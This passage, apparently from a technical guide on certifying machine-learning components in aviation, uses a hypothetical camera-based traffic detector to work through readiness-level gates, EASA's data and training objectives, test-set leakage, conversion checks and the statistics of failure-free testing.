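The value is a whole number from 1 to 10. Suppose the traffic detector has a 1 in 10 chance of sounding a false alarm on a one-hour flight, and the team gives a false alarm a value of 2. The risk is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Encounters happen once every 10 hours, and the detector may silently miss 2 in 1,000 of them, so the chance of a silent miss on that flight is 0.0002. Even with the maximum value of 10, the risk is 0.002. The formula ranks the false alarm a hundred times higher because the scale can't rate a possible collision as more than ten times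 as bad as a trivial nuisance.

MLTRL also has no numerical pass marks for safety, so a panel can approve a detector that misses 1 encounter in 100 if its organisation never set a stricter limit. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a process meant for both translation software and medical devices, but someone has to set the limits before testing begins.

Finally, no review requires anyone from outside the organisation. The Level 8 panel represents all the stakeholders, who may all want the product to ship. NASA, by contrast, tells projects to set up an independent review team when they begin assessing a technology.

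### Adding a human side to each exit

In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, a MODSIM World conference paper, Yalim and Handley (2025) propose a second set of exit conditions. They start from human readiness levels, a nine-level scale that accompanies NASA's and rates how well a design suits the people who will operate and maintain it. The human readiness scale became a US standard in 2021, and they report that the Department of Defense is adopting it.

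Under their dual-exit model, an AI system leaves each level only after both a technical and a social validation. The social side includes interpretability, bias and user trust. They illustrate it with a model that helps maintenance staff decide which repairs to do first:

| Human readiness level | Technical exit | Social exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the maintenance records the model needs | Study the staff's tasks, roles and difficulties in reading the records |
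| 3 | Select candidate models and design experiments to compare them | Set requirements for telling staff how urgent a job is |
| 5 | Check the model's rankings against expert judgement | Have staff prioritise jobs with a realistic prototype |
| 7 | Measure errors on live work orders | Test the complete system with staff, in routine work and emergencies |

The framework's main attraction is that if users don't understand the output, technical success cannot make up for it. However, the example is only a plan, with no results from a working system, and Yalim and Handley acknowledge that evidence of the framework's benefits is still lacking. They also say there are no standard, objective measures for criteria such as "appropriate interpretability", so two panels could judge the same product differently. They think the framework may need to be fundamentally rethought for large language models.

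Most of the interpretability checks concern whether users understand the output. They would not reveal that a network responds to condensation trails, so a useful gate needs separate conditions for how the network works and for the explanation on the display.

### How readiness ratings mislead

*AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020), a European Commission report, used readiness levels for a different purpose, to compare whole AI technologies. It plotted readiness against generality, meaning the range of tasks a technology covers. Narrow technologies could reach high levels, while more general ones were rated much lower. Those ratings are now old, but the method is still useful within a single project. The traffic detector might be at Level 8 in clear daylight and Level 4 at dusk, so "Level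 8" means little on a card that omits the operating limits.

According to the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* page, many supposed AI breakthroughs amount to a widely cited paper or a good benchmark score. On the MLTRL scale, benchmark results belong at Level 2.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* says NASA's scale is probably subject to idiosyncratic variation and has not been thoroughly validated. INCOSE's *NASA technology readiness level assessment using a model based systems engineering framework* reports that contractors often apply the assessment process inconsistently. Science|Business' *European Commission report highlights the challenges of evaluating the maturity of EU* reports that EU project officers lack the resources, tools and expertise to verify claimed levels, although they generally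 consider the scale a good measure.

NASA warns that assessors must make judgement calls and that engineers disagree about terms like "relevant environment". In NASA's own table, the definition of TRL 6 requires a demonstration in an "operational" environment, but the hardware description beside it requires only a "relevant" one, so two assessors reading different columns could rate the same prototype differently.

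Despite these weaknesses, organisations use readiness ratings in multimillion-dollar decisions, as Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues note in *Technology readiness levels* (2020). A gate is harder to misread if its condition specifies a test and a result, such as "the tone sounds within half a second in all 200 trials".

### A separate condition or a weighted score

A panel can score each item, weight the scores and require the total to reach a pass mark. Or it can treat some items as vetoes, so that failing any one of them stops the component, however well it does on the others.

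Suppose the traffic detector reaches Level 7 and the panel uses weighted scores with a pass mark of 80.

| Item | Weight | Score out of 100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality and tests | 25% | 98 | 24.5 |
| Data records | 20% | 95 | 19.0 |
| Detection across the operating limits | 25% | 96 | 24.0 |
| Speed on the flight computer | 15% | 100 | 15.0 |
| Notice to the pilot near the sun | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
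| **Total** | **100%** | | **84.0** |

The detector passes, although the notice appeared in only 10 of 100 test approaches towards the sun. The network misses 1 aircraft in 50 when flying towards the sun, and the pilot gets no notice 90% of the time. The network therefore misses an aircraft without the pilot being notified in 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 of these encounters, or 18 in 1,000. The limit for the whole system is 2 in 1,000.

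The fault barely raises the overall miss rate. Only 4% of encounters are of this kind, so it adds 0.72 silent misses per 1,000 encounters.

A heavier weight doesn't solve this. If an item with weight w scores zero and all the others score perfectly, the total is 100 × (1 − w), which is below 80 only when w is more than 20%. At most four items can have weights that large, and the detector can fail dangerously in more than four ways. The detector can also pass with a low score on a heavily weighted item. An item with a weight of 25% and a score of 20 contributes 5 points, and perfect scores elsewhere bring the total to exactly 80.

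Under the least-ready-part rule, a system with a display at Level 9 and a network at Level 3 is rated Level 3, not the average of 6. A dangerous failure should likewise limit the system's rating instead of being averaged with better results.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) applied the same principle to missing evidence in a trial that used AI for parts of the design and analysis of a wing spar, the main beam in a wing. The AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses were favourable. But the calculation divides the spar into small cells, and there was too little evidence that the stresses would stay nearly the same with smaller cells. The stress criteria therefore did not pass, and an engineer had to judge them. This was one trial by the framework's own author, on design work rather than a learned component in flight, but it shows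 why a favourable result should not make up for missing evidence that the team had promised.

Adding vetoes to a gate makes it more likely to reject a sound component. Suppose a gate has 12 veto conditions, and a sound component has a 5% chance of failing each one by chance. If the failures are independent, the probability that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A sensible panel keeps its vetoes few, ties each to a hazard, and sets the threshold before the test. It can use scores for matters like tidy documentation and for deciding what to improve first.

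Pressure to relax a condition will still arise when a launch date is near, so exceptions should follow a written procedure in which a named person gives the reasons and accepts the remaining risk. For the sun notice, the developer can repair the software or remove flight towards the sun from the operating limits, but better data records won't help.

Interpretability is harder to turn into a veto because it has no agreed measure. People can dispute whether a network is interpretable, so the gate needs a specific claim that a test can disprove, such as that the mark disappears when a tester removes the aircraft from a picture and leaves its trail. If the safety case makes no claim that depends on understanding how the network works, the panel can accept other evidence instead of interpretability evidence, provided it records that decision.

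### A set of gates for the traffic detector

The table below adds safety and interpretability conditions to MLTRL's reviews. It is an original synthesis that no authority or standards body has adopted. The entries apply to the hypothetical traffic detector, which must meet both conditions to pass a gate.

| Gate | Safety condition | Interpretability condition | Evidence due | Who signs | What sends it back |
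|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team has listed the harm from missed, late, misplaced and false warnings | The team has stated who needs to understand what | First card | Research lead | No credible way to limit a listed harm: rethink the idea |
| 1 | An aircraft five pixels wide is detectable in sample pictures | The team has compared the network with a simpler method | Experiment records, including failures | Research colleagues | Aircraft indistinguishable from camera noise: back to 0 |
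| 2 | Operating limits, failure modes and provisional level C are on record | Each interpretability need has a test that the network could fail | Requirements, each with a check | Research lead and safety engineer | A requirement that nobody can test: repeat 2 |
| 3 | If the network stops, the pilot gets a notice | Engineers can replay a miss from stored inputs and internal values | Fault tests and replays | Software lead and safety engineer | A failure that nobody can reproduce: repeat 3 |
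| 4 | Real pictures cover all the operating limits, with misses listed by condition | In sample detections, the network responds to the aircraft and not its trail | Data review, results by sun angle and aircraft type, edited-picture tests | Safety engineer and a pilot | Missing gliders: repeat 4. Responses to trails: back to 2 |
| 5 | The safety assessment supports level C and the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 | Reviewers have access to the weights, data and failed training runs | Safety assessment, supplier contract, the authority's view on the method | Head of safety, independent of the product manager | Assessment gives level A or B: back to 2. Supplier refuses access: back to 4 |
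| 6 | The network misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000, at 95% confidence | The box on the display reflects what triggered the detection, and pilots read it correctly | Results on unseen data, disturbance tests, pilot trials | Head of safety and a reviewer from outside the project | Too many misses: back to 4. Misleading box: repeat 6 |
| 7 | On the aircraft's own equipment, the tone meets its half-second limit and the sun notice always appears in tests | Someone outside the team can trace staged failures to the camera, network or tone software | Critical-scenario tests, comparison of flight and training computers | Outside reviewer | Any failed critical scenario: back to 6 |
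| 8 | Evidence supports at most 2 silent misses in 1,000 for the whole system, and no safety item is open | Every claim about the network's workings has evidence and stated limits | Safety case, shadow-operation records, check of every requirement | Outside reviewer endorses, then the authority decides | A gap in the evidence: back to the gate where it was due |
| 9 | Misses, false alarms and operating conditions stay within limits | Investigators can reconstruct reported failures from recordings | Logs, pilot reports, change records | Developer and operator, at set intervals | Retrained network or new camera: back to 4. Changed display: back to 7 |

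A team that starts at Level 3 with a ready-made network from a supplier must still meet the conditions for the earlier levels at its first gate. Otherwise, it would skip the comparison with a simpler method and the early list of harms.

The more harm a failure could cause, the more evidence a gate requires and the more independent the signer must be. For a system that only counts aircraft for later statistics, a colleague from another team could replace the outside reviewer. For a version that steers the aeroplane, the gate 5 assessment would assign level A, and EASA's current limits would stop the project before the company paid for product development.

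### Should maturity and safety share a scale?

A product's maturity does not determine whether it is safe. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which covers purchases such as weapons and satellites, links immature technology to delays and rising costs.

NASA's exit criteria for TRLs 6 and 7 require the developer to document that test performance agrees with predictions. If engineers predict that the traffic detector will miss 1 aircraft in 50 and it does, the detector meets that criterion, even though its miss rate is twenty times the limit.

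The objection is a good reason not to combine maturity and safety in one number. The card should have separate entries, such as "Level 7 work complete; sun notice failed; interpretability condition met". Tan similarly separates whether the required evidence is in place from the kind of assurance each task needs, and gives no overall score.

The entries can still share a timetable. If safety has its own schedule, a product may reach its final tests before anyone has written down what harm a silent miss could cause. With shared gates, the safety team considers that harm while a new camera or a different kind of model is still affordable.

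Using the same gates for readiness and safety also exposes the safety team to commercial pressure. Lavin and colleagues recommend using readiness levels as performance targets, such as reaching a certain level within a given period. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching Level 8 by December has a reason to judge safety measures leniently, so someone else should sign off on the safety condition.

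## Evidence about the data and the training

Suppose the traffic detector's network misses 4 of 10,000 test encounters, well within its limit. That score means little if the network trained on almost the same pictures as the test uses, if the labellers overlooked the faintest aircraft, or if the aeroplane carries a different version of the network. A reviewer has to rule out such problems before relying on the score, and most of the evidence needed is in the development records.

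### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements leading down the left side to the code and tests leading back up the right. EASA draws a W for learned components because the team verifies the network twice, first after training it on development computers and again after converting it to the form that runs on the device, which EASA calls the inference model.

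| Step | Record | Question for the reviewer | Sign of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Operating-domain ranges and required data quality | What must the pictures contain? | An operating limit with no matching data requirement |
| Collection and labelling | Source log, labelling rules, label checks | Where did each picture and label come from? | All the pictures come from one camera |
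| Separation | List of which encounters went into which set | Could the network have learned the test answers? | One flight appears in two sets |
| Learning management | Model design, training plan, pass marks | What did the team decide before training? | Pass marks dated after the results |
| Training | Training curves and results of every run | Can the team repeat the result? | Records of the best run only |
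| Verification | Test results for each requirement and condition | Does the trained network do its job? | Retraining after a failed test, then reuse of the same test set |
| Conversion | List of changes, allowed differences, comparison | Does the converted network behave the same way? | Differences that nobody has explained |
| Verification on the device | Tests on the flight computer with its camera | Does it still work there? | Tests with stored pictures only |
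| Final check | Coverage of requirements and conditions | Did the team check everything it promised to? | A requirement without a test |

The team will repeat parts of this process. For example, if the network does badly at verification, the team may have to collect more pictures.

### What the pictures must contain

Before collecting data, the applicant writes data quality requirements. They cover the accuracy, resolution and origin of the data, how people label it, how the team protects it from corruption, and how independent the data sets must be.

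The traffic detector's labels need particular care. At 1,550 metres a small aeroplane is five pixels wide, so a box drawn one pixel off is out by a fifth of the aircraft's width. Overlooking the aircraft altogether is worse, because the network is then trained to treat a faint speck as sky, and missing the same speck in testing isn't counted as an error. If labellers overlook the aircraft in 5 encounters per 1,000, the test cannot show that the network misses it in at most 1 per 1,000. To avoid relying on eyesight, the team could record the positions of both aeroplanes in staged encounters and calculate where the other aircraft must appear in each picture.

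A network can learn the wrong feature from correctly labeled pictures if the pictures are too alike. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detecting network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape, and the network had apparently learned to associate that shape with helicopters.

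A complete data set has examples from the whole operational design domain, while a representative one has them in the proportions that occur in service. These aims can conflict, because a network may need more examples of a rare condition to learn it than a representative set would contain.

The proportions of different kinds of encounter in the data also affect the score. In the safety assessment, the traffic detector's network misses 2% of encounters with the sun behind the other aircraft and about 0.01% of the rest.

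| Share of test encounters with the sun behind the aircraft | Misses per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 4%, as in service | 9 |
| 20% | 41 |

The same network could score very well or very badly depending on the proportion of sun encounters in the test. The team may add extra sun encounters to the training set, but it has to calculate the overall test score with the proportions that occur in service.

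For simple quantities such as height or brightness, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. Pictures are harder to check because nobody can list every possible background. One method that EASA describes reduces each picture to a point on a two- or three-dimensional plot, where gaps and dense clusters may reveal missing or over-represented kinds of pictures. EASA wants the applicant to set the requirements for such a method before choosing it, so that the team doesn't pick whichever method makes its data look best.

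EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find better tools for this. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They tried methods first on small, familiar data sets, then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

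In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues report that almost no tools are designed to measure completeness or representativeness. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, and none of the tools they tested could isolate even some of them. The results for tables and images were encouraging but needed expert interpretation, and those for speech were not helpful. Measuring what is missing is difficult because it requires knowing everything that can occur, and how often. A completeness score from a software tool is therefore not enough. The applicant also needs a written argument from people who know the flying conditions, and the reviewer needs someone qualified to challenge it.

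### Covering every pair of conditions

EASA also asks the applicant to evaluate performance across all pairs of operating-domain parameters. Suppose the traffic detector's team uses six parameters (height, sun angle, haze, bank angle, aircraft type and background) and divides each into four values, such as sky, cloud, land and water for the background. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 full combinations, but only 15 × 16 = 240 pairs of values to cover, because there are 15 ways to choose two parameters and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values.

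Each encounter has a value for all six parameters, so it covers 15 pairs of values. About 20 well-chosen combinations, less than half a per cent of the 4,096 possible, can cover all 240 pairs.

This reduction leaves most combinations of three conditions untested. There are 20 ways to choose three parameters, each with 4³ = 64 sets of values, which gives 1,280 triples. Each full combination of parameter values covers 20 triples, so 20 full combinations cover at most 400 and leave at least 880 untested. One of these might be a glider in front of a cloud near the sun. The network could pass with a glider in front of a cloud, a glider near the sun and an airliner in front of a cloud near the sun, yet miss the glider when all three conditions coincide.

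The choice of values can hide problems too. If each sun-angle value spans 45 degrees, an encounter 40 degrees from the sun counts the same as one 2 degrees away. A condition that nobody listed, such as a scratched lens, doesn't appear in the count. EASA's objective does not specify how finely to divide each parameter or how many encounters each pair needs, so the reviewer should ask for the number of encounters in each of the 240 pairs and the reasons for the divisions. The team should also add triples that engineers or pilots have reason to fear.

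### Keeping the test set separate

EASA requires separate training, validation and test sets. The team uses the first two to build and tune the network and reserves the test set for verifying it, first after training and again on the device.

Data leakage occurs when information reserved for testing influences the development of the model. Suppose each encounter produces 100 pictures, and a program randomly picks 10% of all pictures for testing. The chance that an encounter contributes no pictures to the test set is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Nearly every encounter therefore ends up in both training and testing, and the network can do well on the test by recognising scenes from its training data.

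EASA says that for safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other two sets. The random split literally meets that condition, since no picture appears twice, but it is still a bad split because neighbouring pictures are almost identical. The team should assign each flight to a single set, and preferably keep some aircraft and airfields out of training.

Leakage is common even in the work of trained researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, surveyed published reviews and found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers had claimed that complex models predicted much better than logistic regression. All four had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantially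 better.

In one of the four, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. EASA lists filling gaps with the average of the data set as a normal cleaning step, so a reviewer should check that the average comes from the training set alone. The 294 papers show that leakage can get past both experts and peer reviewers. They can't be used to estimate the leakage rate for aviation products, or even for science, because the survey counted known cases.

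A test set can also become less independent with repeated use. EASA warns that a team may need a new, independent test set if it changes the data or the training settings in response to a failure. A team that tests twenty versions and keeps the best has used the test set for tuning, even if it never trained on the test images. To detect this, the reviewer needs a log of every use of the test set.

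### When equal scores hide different behaviour

Before training, the applicant records how the team will choose the model and set its starting weights, which error the training should reduce, and what results are acceptable. For now, the applicant also has to confirm that the network can't keep learning in service. During training, the team records changes in the error and the results on the validation set. EASA wants evidence that the team can reproduce the process.

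EASA also asks for a numerical bound on the generalisation gap. In MLEAP's aviation tasks, Belkacem and colleagues got precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are misleading, because they are negatively correlated with how well it generalises. The traffic detector's developer would probably have to rely mainly on a large test set.

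Even a clean test set may not show how a network will behave on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2022) trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

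They call this underspecification. Many networks can do equally well on the training and test data, and the data do not determine which of them training will produce. They found a similar effect in networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had similar scores on familiar types of camera, but their scores varied more on a type absent from training. The traffic detector could have the same problem if the factory changed its camera supplier.

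The variation among copies of the network shows that the ordinary test cannot distinguish a copy that handles an unfamiliar condition well from one that handles it badly. The developer therefore has to test the chosen copy on the conditions where copies disagree. Variation among the other copies is not itself a fault in the product, because the developer installs only one. The experiment also doesn't show how often networks fail in normal use, because the pixelated pictures were so poor that every copy did badly.

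The analysis required by EASA's objective LM-11 can reveal those conditions. It measures how stable the training is when, for example, the training examples, labels, starting weights or settings change. The traffic detector's team could train ten networks with different seeds and ten more with a different tenth of the training encounters left out each time. The team would then compare the networks' misses by sun angle, background and aircraft type, and on pictures from other cameras. The reviewer should see all twenty results. If eighteen networks miss gliders in haze and the developer submits one of the other two, the reviewer needs to know whether that network is better or was just lucky on a few test encounters.

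EASA treats the stability of the finished network separately. The team has to test how the network responds to small disturbances such as camera noise, and to harsh conditions such as fog, unusual inputs and images designed to fool it. Mathematical proof can help, but current methods mostly cover small regions around particular inputs.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Conversion usually begins with freezing the weights and removing the parts of the network used only for training. Engineers may then change the file format, use a different number format or rearrange the calculations to run faster. More substantial changes include pruning, which removes some of the weights, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely. If such a change affects the network's behaviour, EASA requires the team to return to the learning stage and verify the modified network there.

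The team first specifies which properties conversion must preserve and how much the outputs may differ. A limit on the difference in scores can allow important changes. Suppose the software marks an aircraft when the network's score is above 0.5, and a faint aircraft scores 0.503 on the training computer but 0.498 on the flight computer. If the allowed difference is 0.01, the comparison passes even though the aircraft no longer appears on the pilot's display.

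The versions before and after conversion can also have the same total score but miss different encounters. If each misses 4 of 10,000 encounters and none of the misses overlap, conversion has changed the result in 8 encounters without changing the score. The team should compare the versions encounter by encounter and explain each change.

Running the same test pictures through the model before and after conversion gives useful evidence, but it cannot prove that the two versions agree on all other pictures. EASA expects applicants to need specific verification methods, such as formal mathematical ones, to show that conversion preserved the required properties. For a large network, such a proof may cover only some properties, so the record should state which the team proved and which it only tested.

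EASA also calls for an analysis of the differences between the two computers, including their mathematical libraries, unless the team repeats the complete verification on the flight computer. The team tests the installed network first on the flight computer and then with realistic connections to the rest of the system, including the camera. The second round can reveal faults that tests with stored pictures would miss, such as a camera that delivers its colours in a different order.

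### Checking the checks

Near the end, the applicant carries out what EASA calls "verification of verification". The applicant confirms that its test procedures were correct, that every requirement has a test, that every unexpected result has a justification and that the test data cover the whole operational design domain. It also reconsiders the domain. For example, if test flights show that vibration blurs the pictures at certain engine speeds, the applicant should add blur to the domain's parameters.

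These checks are possible only if the team knows which data, software and weights produced each result. Configuration control means identifying every version, approving changes, recording problems and keeping old versions retrievable. EASA applies it to the network, the collected data, the three data sets and the tools that transformed the data. The traffic detector's team could give each file a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

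A reviewer can test the team's records by choosing a weight file from a flight computer and asking the team to find the training run, data and labels that produced it, then reproduce the test score. If the team can't do this, the reviewer has no good reason to believe that the score belongs to the installed network. If someone corrected 200 labels without changing the version number, for example, the team could no longer tell from the version number which labels the network was trained on.

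### Pre-trained models with missing histories

Many vision systems start with a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of general pictures. In transfer learning, engineers train such a network further for a new task. They often freeze the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and colours, and retrain the later ones. This saves data and time, but the network's supplier may not know, or may not disclose, which pictures it used and how it obtained them.

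A team that further trains an existing model without records of its original training data takes on several risks. The data may include pictures that the team later uses for testing, which would be leakage. It may also lack whole types of aircraft, or someone may have deliberately altered it, an attack called data poisoning. Further training does not necessarily remove the effects.

EASA's guidance allows an applicant to reuse a trained model after assessing whether the old and new purposes, operating domains and performance requirements match, and whether the documentation is adequate. An applicant that buys a finished model and uses it unchanged needs its own test set but no training or validation set. It may rely on the supplier's documents for many of the training objectives, such as the stability analysis. If those documents are inadequate, the objectives apply to the applicant, which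 may be unable to meet them without the original data.

All the learning and implementation objectives apply to transfer learning, as do nearly all the data objectives. EASA is less clear about how far these objectives cover the original training. The traffic detector's team could document every picture it added and still know nothing about the millions used to train the early layers.

The applicant must also analyse functions of a bought model that the product doesn't use, and prepare to deactivate them. Deactivating a function is easier in ordinary software, where an engineer can often disconnect a whole routine. A general vision network used to recognise aircraft might also recognise dogs and bicycles. The team can block those outputs, but the weights behind them may also help the network recognise aircraft.

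When records are missing, the applicant has a few substitutes to offer the authority:

- **Supplier access.** A contract can give an independent reviewer access to the data and training records, even if the supplier won't release them to the developer.
- **New test flights.** Pictures taken after the supplier finished training cannot have been in its collection. They rule out direct copying, though not shared gaps such as too few gliders.
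- **A comparison network.** The team trains a second network from scratch on documented data. If it does nearly as well, the team can install it and avoid the problem. If not, the comparison shows how much the product depends on the unknown data.
- **A narrower use.** The applicant can limit the operating domain to conditions that its own tests cover well, or give the component a less critical job.

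EASA allows reverse engineering to produce missing records when a component moves to a higher assurance level. An applicant might propose something similar for a bought model, such as examining which features its early layers respond to. This could reveal what the network learned, but not where its training images came from or who labelled them. For the level C traffic detector, training from scratch may cost less than convincing the authority to accept a model without those records. A team that wants to use a pre-trained model should settle whether the missing records are acceptable before paying for test flights.

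## How many tests support a claimed failure rate

Testing must show with 95% confidence that the traffic detector's network misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000. A short test can't show this, even with clean data and good records. A network that misses 1 encounter in 50 still has a 13% chance of detecting every aircraft in 100 encounters.

### The failure-free test

Suppose the network misses each encounter with probability p, and the result of one encounter has no bearing on the next. It detects the aircraft in one encounter with probability 1 − p, and in n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A network exactly at the limit should have only a 5% chance of passing, so the developer sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for n using natural logarithms:

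n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 encounters without a miss. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so a reviewer can check a claim by dividing 3 by the number of failure-free tests.

The test is hard on good networks. One that misses 4 encounters in 10,000 is well within the limit but has only a 30% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. The developer can allow a miss if the test is longer. The chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one must then equal 5%:

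(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This gives about 4,740 encounters. The same method works for any number of misses.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Flight hours, at one encounter per 10 hours | Chance of passing for a network that misses 4 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,950 | 30% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 47,400 | 43% |
| 4 | 9,150 | 91,500 | 69% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 169,600 | 92% |

The team has to choose a row before the test begins. If it plans for no misses but extends the test to 4,740 encounters after seeing one, the probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6% for a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit.

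A network that passes can have less than a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Suppose a developer produces 90 networks that are just over the limit for every 10 that miss 4 in 10,000. About 3 of the 10 good networks and 4.5 of the 90 bad ones will pass the failure-free test, so 60% of the networks that pass are bad.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so their results are not independent. If a developer has too few encounters, counting each frame as a separate test overstates the evidence. For example, 30 encounters with 100 frames each provide 3,000 frames, but fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

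Suppose an encounter has m frames, each result has variance σ², and the results of any two frames have correlation r. The average of the m results then has variance (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r). An average of k independent results would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tests that the frames are worth. For n frames in total, it is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 100 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, one encounter counts as 100/90.1, or about 1.1 tests, so the 3,000 frames count as about 33 tests. If the network passes all of them, the developer can claim only that it misses fewer than about 9% of encounters, a rate almost ninety times the limit.

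The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only approximate for a test with no failures. The team also has to estimate r. Counting each encounter once is simpler and safer. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) similarly count each decision by a self-driving car's safety monitor as one test, rather than each camera or laser reading. They warn that even successive decisions may be related.

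### Staged encounters and simulation

One aeroplane flying 1,000 hours a year would need 30 years to collect 2,995 chance encounters. The developer can instead hire a second aeroplane to fly converging courses. At six encounters an hour, collecting the same number takes about 500 flying hours.

Staged encounters on the same flight are also related, because they share an aircraft type, the weather and much of the light. If a flight includes 30 encounters whose results have a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 8 independent tests (30/3.9). The team would need about 11,700 such encounters to match 2,995 independent ones. With only three per flight, it would need about 3,600 encounters, but these would require about 1,200 flights.

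A simulator can produce thousands of encounters overnight, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) counts simulated tests as evidence only to the extent that people can trust the simulator. The team can establish that trust by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing the network's results one by one. If the results agree in all of 500 encounters, the failure-free formula lets the team claim at 95% confidence only that simulation and reality disagree in fewer than 6 encounters per 1,000. That limit is six times the miss rate the developer wants to demonstrate, so even a million simulated encounters without a miss would not be enough on their own to demonstrate it.

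The team learns more from the comparison if it examines the network's scores as well as its detections, and concentrates on difficult conditions. For example, if the simulator draws the sun's glare too weakly, the network may detect simulated aircraft that it would miss in real flight. The reviewer should also ask how the team chose the simulated encounters, and whether the network trained on pictures from the same simulator, since it may then do better on simulated aircraft than on real ones.

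Simulation is easier to defend as a way to find failures. If the network misses a simulated glider against haze, the team can repeat the encounter in flight and check whether it also misses a real one.

### Generalisation bounds

One of the simplest ways to get the bound on the generalisation gap that EASA asks for is Hoeffding's inequality. If a team tests a fixed model on n independent samples, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the observed rate by more than ε is at most:

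exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln(20) / (2ε²). For an error of at most 0.001, the team needs about 1.5 million samples. If each sample is an encounter, that means 15 million flight hours, 500 times as many as the failure-free test requires.

Hoeffding's inequality needs so many tests because it has to work for any error rate, so it allows for the largest possible variance. A pass-or-fail result with error rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but only about 0.001 when p is 1 in 1,000. The failure-free test needs fewer tests because it uses the fact that a long run without a miss is very unlikely unless the error rate is small. Making the limit ten times stricter requires 10 times as many tests with the failure-free method and 100 times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. However, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a bound when the network makes many mistakes.

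Both methods require the team to fix the network before the test. Neither works on the training data, because training chose the network for doing well on those very pictures. A bound based on training data has to cover every network that training could have produced. If there are K of them, the probability above becomes K × exp(−2nε²), and the margin at 95% confidence is:

ε = √(ln(K / 0.05) / (2n))

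The traffic detector has five million weights. If each takes 32 bits of memory, there are 2¹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. With a million independent training pictures, ε is about 7.4, so the bound allows the true error rate to be about 740 percentage points higher than the training error. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound places no useful limit on the true error rate.

The bound is correct, but it fully accounts for networks that training would almost never produce. Researchers have more refined measures of complexity, but MLEAP's bounds for deep networks were still inconclusive. A separate test set avoids the problem because it is used to test only one network, so the number of weights doesn't matter.

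### One failure in a billion hours

The most critical functions on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which makes the combined risk higher.

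By the failure-free formula, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The autonomous version of the traffic detector could face this requirement if any miss could be catastrophic. At one encounter every 10 hours, one miss per billion hours equals one miss per 100 million encounters, so the developer would need about 300 million encounters without a miss.

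In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, the expected wait is more than a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

One way around the limit that both papers consider is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. But frequent faults show up first, so progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs and found that discovering the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

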